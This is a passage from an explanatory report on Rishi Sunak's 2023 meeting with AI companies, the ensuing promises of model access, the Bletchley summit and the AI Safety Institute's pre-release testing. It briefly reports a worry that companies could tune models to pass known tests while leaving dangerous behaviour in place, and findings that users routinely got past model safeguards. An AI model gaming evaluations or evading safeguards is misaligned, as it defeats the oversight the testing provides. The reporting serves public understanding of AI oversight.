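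Sunak said he had never met Anthropic one to one as Prime Minister, and the Cabinet Office confirmed this. His statement agrees with his returns from January 2023 onwards and covers his first weeks in office in late 2022. He named Amodei as one of the people he met in May 2023.

ACOBA concluded that nobody could reasonably see Sunak's job as a reward. He had few dealings with Anthropic, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made about the company specifically, rather than the whole sector. The finding seems fair on that evidence, but the evidence was narrow. In its letter, the committee discussed the summit and the AI Safety Institute as policies that could have benefited a company like Anthropic, but it did not mention the promise of access, the only thing Sunak is supposed to have obtained from Amodei in person.

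The committee did have a "reasonable concern" that the appointment could seem to offer Anthropic unfair access and influence within government, especially while countries were arguing about how to regulate AI. It set these conditions for the two men:

- Neither could ever use privileged information from his time in government.
- For two years after leaving office, neither could lobby the British government for Anthropic or advise the company on British government bids and contracts.
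- For the same two years, Booth-Smith could not deal with the government on Anthropic's behalf at all or advise on policies he had worked on. Sunak could not initiate any such contact, and he had to keep to strategy, economics and geopolitics where these did not conflict with his time as Prime Minister.

Sunak and Booth-Smith left government in July 2024, so the two-year limits ended in July 2026. The ban on using privileged information has no end date, and Parliament's rules against paid lobbying apply for as long as Sunak sits in the Commons and Booth-Smith in the Lords. The committee had told both men to report any change in their roles, but it closed in the same month it published its letter to Sunak.

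In both letters, ACOBA, which vetted ministers' later jobs, cited the joint statement rather than the transparency return as its source for the meeting.

### Freedom of information requests

No minutes, briefing or attendance list for the roundtable appears to have been released under the Freedom of Information Act. Minutes would resolve most of the open questions, and somebody probably took notes, since Perrigo describes several officials at the table.

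People have used the returns to identify other meetings and obtain such papers. In April 2025 someone asked for the briefings and readouts from five meetings that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, held with companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) released part of the material within two months. Someone else asked for the minutes, attendance list and briefing for Sunak's January 2023 meeting with BP. The Prime Minister's Office confirmed that it held relevant information, according to a Cabinet Office letter.

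A decision by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates these requests, shows the obstacles more clearly. It concerned the note of a meeting between Lord Petitgas, one of Sunak's special advisers, and the Indian conglomerate Reliance Industries. The Cabinet Office first withheld the whole note as commercially sensitive and later released a redacted version. In December 2025 the ICO (2025) ruled that the Cabinet Office could withhold the rest to protect commercial interests and personal data.

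A request about the roundtable would probably end the same way, and the companies could fairly call any passage on unreleased models commercially sensitive. Sunak's briefing might reveal more than the minutes. Officials would have written it before the meeting, so it could show whether Downing Street already knew about the extinction statement and whether Sunak planned to ask for access.

### Sources for each fact

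| Fact about the meeting | Source |
|---|---|
| The three companies attended | Sunak's return; UK Government joint statement |
| Their chief executives came in person | Joint statement, by job title; Sunak's Twitter post, by name |
| Chloe Smith attended | Joint statement |
| Liam Booth-Smith attended as an observer | ACOBA letter on Booth-Smith |
| The companies' advisers attended | TIME only |
| The discussion covered existential threats | Joint statement; TIME gives similar detail |
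| The companies agreed to work with the taskforce | Joint statement |
| Sunak asked about a declaration on AI risk | TIME only, and the dates are doubtful |
| Sunak invited the chief executives to a summit | TIME only |
| The companies agreed that day to give access before release | TIME only |
| Sunak had no one-to-one meeting with Anthropic as Prime Minister | ACOBA letter to Sunak; his returns are consistent with it |

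## From the meeting to the Bletchley summit and access to models

The roundtable took place while the government was rethinking the purpose of its AI taskforce. A month earlier, on 24 April 2023, Sunak and Donelan had announced the first £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* set out mostly economic aims. The taskforce would build "sovereign" British AI capabilities and spend its money on "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", with the first pilots in public services due within six months. Safety featured mainly as a way to give businesses and the public enough trust to adopt the technology.

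By 12 June, seven weeks later, Sunak was describing the same £100 million as more money for AI safety than any other government was spending. The roundtable, Hinton's warnings and the extinction statement of 30 May may each have contributed to this, but the dates alone are not enough to separate their effects.

### The summit's announcement and the promise of access

The government announced the summit on 7 June in a press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. The release lists the roundtable among Sunak's recent conversations about AI risk, along with talks at the G7. This is the most direct official link between the meeting and the summit, and it was public four months before the return came out. The release includes welcoming quotes from Hassabis and Amodei but none from Altman, and it doesn't mention access to models.

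Sunak said at London Tech Week on 12 June that the three companies had promised "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety work, according to the UK Government transcript. He said this would help to build better evaluations, which test what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

Because the promise was of early or priority access, a company could arguably have kept it without ever showing the government an unreleased model. Early access suggests seeing a model before the public does, but priority access could mean only a faster or more generous service on a model that anyone can already use.

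For *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*, Morrison asked all three companies how the access to their models would work. Only Anthropic replied, saying just that it supported Sunak's work on safety and looked forward to collaborating. A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) still described it as unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

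### What access could mean

An outside tester can have roughly three levels of access to a model:

| Kind of access | Where the model runs | What testers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat interface, or an API (a channel through which software sends prompts) | The company's servers | Ask questions and read the answers |
| Deeper access | The company's servers | Also, for example, retrain the model on new data or try a version without its safeguards |
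| Model weights | The government's own computers | Study the model's inner workings and test it out of the company's sight |

The level of access limits what a test can show. If a model refuses to help with a weapon when asked through a chat window, it may lack the knowledge, or its safeguards may be blocking the answer. Testers who can remove the safeguards can more easily tell which is true. Government testers who hold the weights can also use secret material in a test, such as details of a nuclear or biological weapon, because the prompts never leave government hardware.

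The risks to a company rise in the same order. Anyone who obtains the weights, including by theft, has the product. *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) discussed a compromise in which outside researchers get the minimum access their work requires.

### The negotiations over weights and logs

TIME is the only source for how the government and the companies negotiated these points. When Sunak made his announcement, a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what had been promised. Over the following weeks the government asked for the weights, and relations with the companies became strained.

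The companies considered the request unacceptable. They had spent millions of dollars protecting their models from theft, and giving the weights to one government would make it harder to refuse others, including undemocratic ones. Officials soon realised they could run their intended tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately conceded that they should never have made it.

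It was also an odd request to make that summer, because the government had almost nobody who could have used the weights. When Ian Hogarth became the taskforce's chair in June, DSIT employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. According to TIME, AISI still lacked the infrastructure and expertise to examine the weights of frontier models in January 2025. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told the magazine, "We will ask again, more intensely, if we need that access in the future".

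Testing on the companies' own servers created a different problem, because their staff might watch. Some researchers worried that a company that knew the questions could adjust its model to pass while leaving the dangerous behaviour in place. The two sides settled on a compromise:

- The companies would not log AISI's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves.
- The testers would not type classified information into the models.

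To keep their side of this, testers use harmless substitutes. Irving's example is that a model that can give detailed laboratory advice on a safe virus could do the same for a dangerous one. This seems a reasonable way to measure what a model knows, but it is less useful for testing safeguards, since a question about a harmless virus may not trigger them. The government presumably also has to take the companies' word that they keep no logs.

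Officials decided that keeping the companies friendly was more important than pressing them. According to TIME, the companies largely determined what the promise Sunak had obtained from them meant.

### The taskforce's progress reports

The government's public descriptions of the promise changed over the next few months. On 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote in its first progress report that the companies had "already committed to giving us deep model access". It attributed this commitment to Sunak's announcement, but Sunak hadn't used the word "deep". If TIME's chronology is right, the companies had probably refused the deepest kind of access by the time the report came out.

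The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) was more candid in its second progress report, on 30 October. It described the June promise as "early and deeper access" and said it had been working with the companies since then "to secure" it. So 140 days after Sunak's speech, and two days before the summit, the taskforce was still negotiating for the access he had announced.

The taskforce had made faster progress on hiring. Its researchers' combined experience in frontier AI, the measure it used, rose from three years in June to 50 in early September and 150 by the end of October. The measure is crude, but it suggests that by the summit the government could have made some use of a model if a company had provided one.

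### The companies' safety policies

In September Donelan asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government's list of policies also includes Inflection.

On the same day, the government published its own list of good practices. These included inviting outsiders to attack a model to find weaknesses, and deciding in advance which dangerous capabilities would lead a company to slow down or pause its work. Officials stressed that companies did not have to follow the list.

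Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies with the government's 42 recommendations in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* and found that the policies fell short. The comparison is a little harsh, because the policies and the recommendations came out on the same day. Still, the companies had shown that they would publish documents when a minister asked, which was a much smaller concession than handing over an unreleased model.

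### The summit and its statement on testing

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On the first day, 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of AI, as did the European Union. The agreement on testing came on the second day, which China did not attend.

That agreement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including the three from the roundtable. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models, and acknowledged that tests should take place before and after release. But they set no deadline, no minimum level of access and no penalty for releasing an untested model.

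The participants also gave each government a role in seeing that outsiders test models "developed within their countries". On a plain reading, that role would fall chiefly to the United States for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Britain's best claim would be to the models of Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but an American owner. The participants added that this would not limit what governments could do to protect their own citizens from models used in their countries.

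Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called this a "landmark agreement" and also welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". Kinnard (2023), in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, reported that these companies included OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection.

Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, observed that Sunak did not explain how the new agreement differed from the one in June, if it did at all. Sunak also did not say whether governments would receive model weights or only API access. According to TIME's later account, British officials had already given up on getting the weights, so Sunak could have answered the second question but may not have wanted to draw attention to that.

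The new agreement covered more companies and more governments, but an official document from the same month suggests that the companies' promise to Britain was still fragile. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the summit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) notes that the companies had pledged priority access to the taskforce, then says: "We will seek that these companies will also provide access for the Institute". If the companies had made a firm agreement with the government as a whole, a change of name would not have required a new request.

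The same document completed the change of purpose that had begun in the spring. AISI took over the taskforce's safety research, while the work on public services and British AI capability stayed with DSIT. AISI would not be a regulator, declare any system safe, or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

### Tests before release

AISI could do some of its work without privileged access. Before the summit, its researchers gave a set of language models from 2021 to 2023 the same 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60%. Working with the British company Faculty AI, they also found that users could get past a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting. But such work mostly reveals dangers in models that people are already using, and early access was supposed to let AISI find them sooner.

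In *AI Safety Institute: third progress report*, published on 5 February 2024, Hogarth (2024) made the first official claim that AISI had begun testing models from leading companies before release, without naming any. He also wrote that nine companies had agreed to such tests at Bletchley. The summit statement lists ten, so he probably counted Google and Google DeepMind as one.

Four days later the AI Safety Institute (2024) explained that it could not test every model. It chose which ones to test by estimating the risk of harmful capabilities, based on factors such as how much computing power a company had used in training and how widely available the model would be. It kept its methods confidential so that companies could not prepare for the tests, and planned to publish only selected results.

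In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not given AISI access to their models before release. The report was more damaging for OpenAI, which was one of the three companies in Sunak's June 2023 announcement. Meta had joined only the vaguer agreement at the summit, although it had accepted there that models should be tested before release.

OpenAI later allowed at least one such test. By January 2025, according to TIME, AISI had tested 16 models, including at least three before their public launch:

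- **Google's Gemini Ultra.** Three people told TIME about this test, which nobody had reported before. Two of them said that it found no significant new risks. Google released the model in February 2024, so this may well be the testing that Hogarth had announced.
- **Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.** Anthropic disclosed the test when it launched the model.
- **OpenAI's o1.** OpenAI did the same.

Within 19 months of Sunak's speech, each company from the roundtable had therefore provided at least one model before release. That is more than his critics in April 2024 had reason to expect. The total is still modest, though the AI Safety Institute may have run other tests that neither it nor the companies disclosed. The institute referred to "several" without giving a number.

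The published findings are uneven too. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested a version of Claude and found it better than any other model they had tried at software tasks that could speed up AI research. They also found that users could "routinely" get around its safeguards. These results were useful and unflattering to Anthropic, but AISI often doesn't publish its results or disclose whether a company acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the tests made any model safer.

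Irving told TIME that the science behind the tests is too weak to rule out all risks. He said that, with the current level of access, some of the experiments that would give more confidence can probably be done only inside the companies.

### The institute under Labour

Labour won the July 2024 election and kept AISI, but changed its emphasis. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and added a team on criminal misuse. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported the government's statement that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Hogarth insisted that the institute had focused on security from the start. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's plans from a year earlier, which included AI's effects on society among the main areas for testing.

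On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services, and said it would seek similar agreements with other companies. There is no evidence that the agreement affected any test, but it gave the government another reason to stay on good terms with a company whose models it was examining. Ministers who hope to use a product also have some interest in hearing that it is safe.

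The arrangement was still voluntary in November 2025, when Sunak defended it in an interview with the columnist Parmy Olson.

### Voluntary or binding access

In *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, Olson (2025) quotes Sunak as saying that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", because companies such as OpenAI were "working really well" with the researchers in London who tested their models. Olson thought his view had softened considerably since the summit. The change seems smaller, because in November 2023 he was already arguing against rushing to regulate, and his government had no plans for an AI law. In both years he wanted the state to test models and put off legislation.

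Sunak was by then advising Anthropic. He had held much the same view in office, so he probably doesn't hold it because of the job, but the job makes him a less independent witness on how well the companies behave.

There is a reasonable case for his position. AISI was testing unreleased models within months of its launch, and Parliament would probably have taken longer to pass a bill. Britain also has little power over companies based in the United States. A hostile company could delay releasing its products in Britain or move investment elsewhere. AISI's researchers might also learn less from a company that did only what the law required.

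"We want to preserve our relationships with labs", Irving told TIME, adding that this was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime". He meant that AISI depends on the companies it examines, so it has a reason to avoid upsetting them. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, made a broader criticism at the summit, quoted in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*: "Voluntary commitments are good but will not be meaningful without more accountability."

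Much depends on whether the companies would still cooperate when it required a sacrifice. Most of what AISI is known to have received was fairly easy to give. When the government asked for the model weights, a bigger concession, the companies refused and the government backed down. A test that threatened to delay a major launch would better show how far they will cooperate, but neither side has reported one.

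Parliament could require companies to give AISI access to each new model for a set period before selling it in Britain. The law would not have to require access to the weights, and could leave the method of access to negotiation. OpenAI and Anthropic both have London offices and British customers, so such a law would have some force, but a company could still release a model everywhere else first.

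Before the 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. But Andy Burnham, now Prime Minister, has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

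Burnham set out his plan on 30 November 2026 in a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. The compact would cover independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Sunak was asking the companies for something close to independent checks in 2023. Unless the compact leads to a law, AISI will still need a company's consent to test its models before release.
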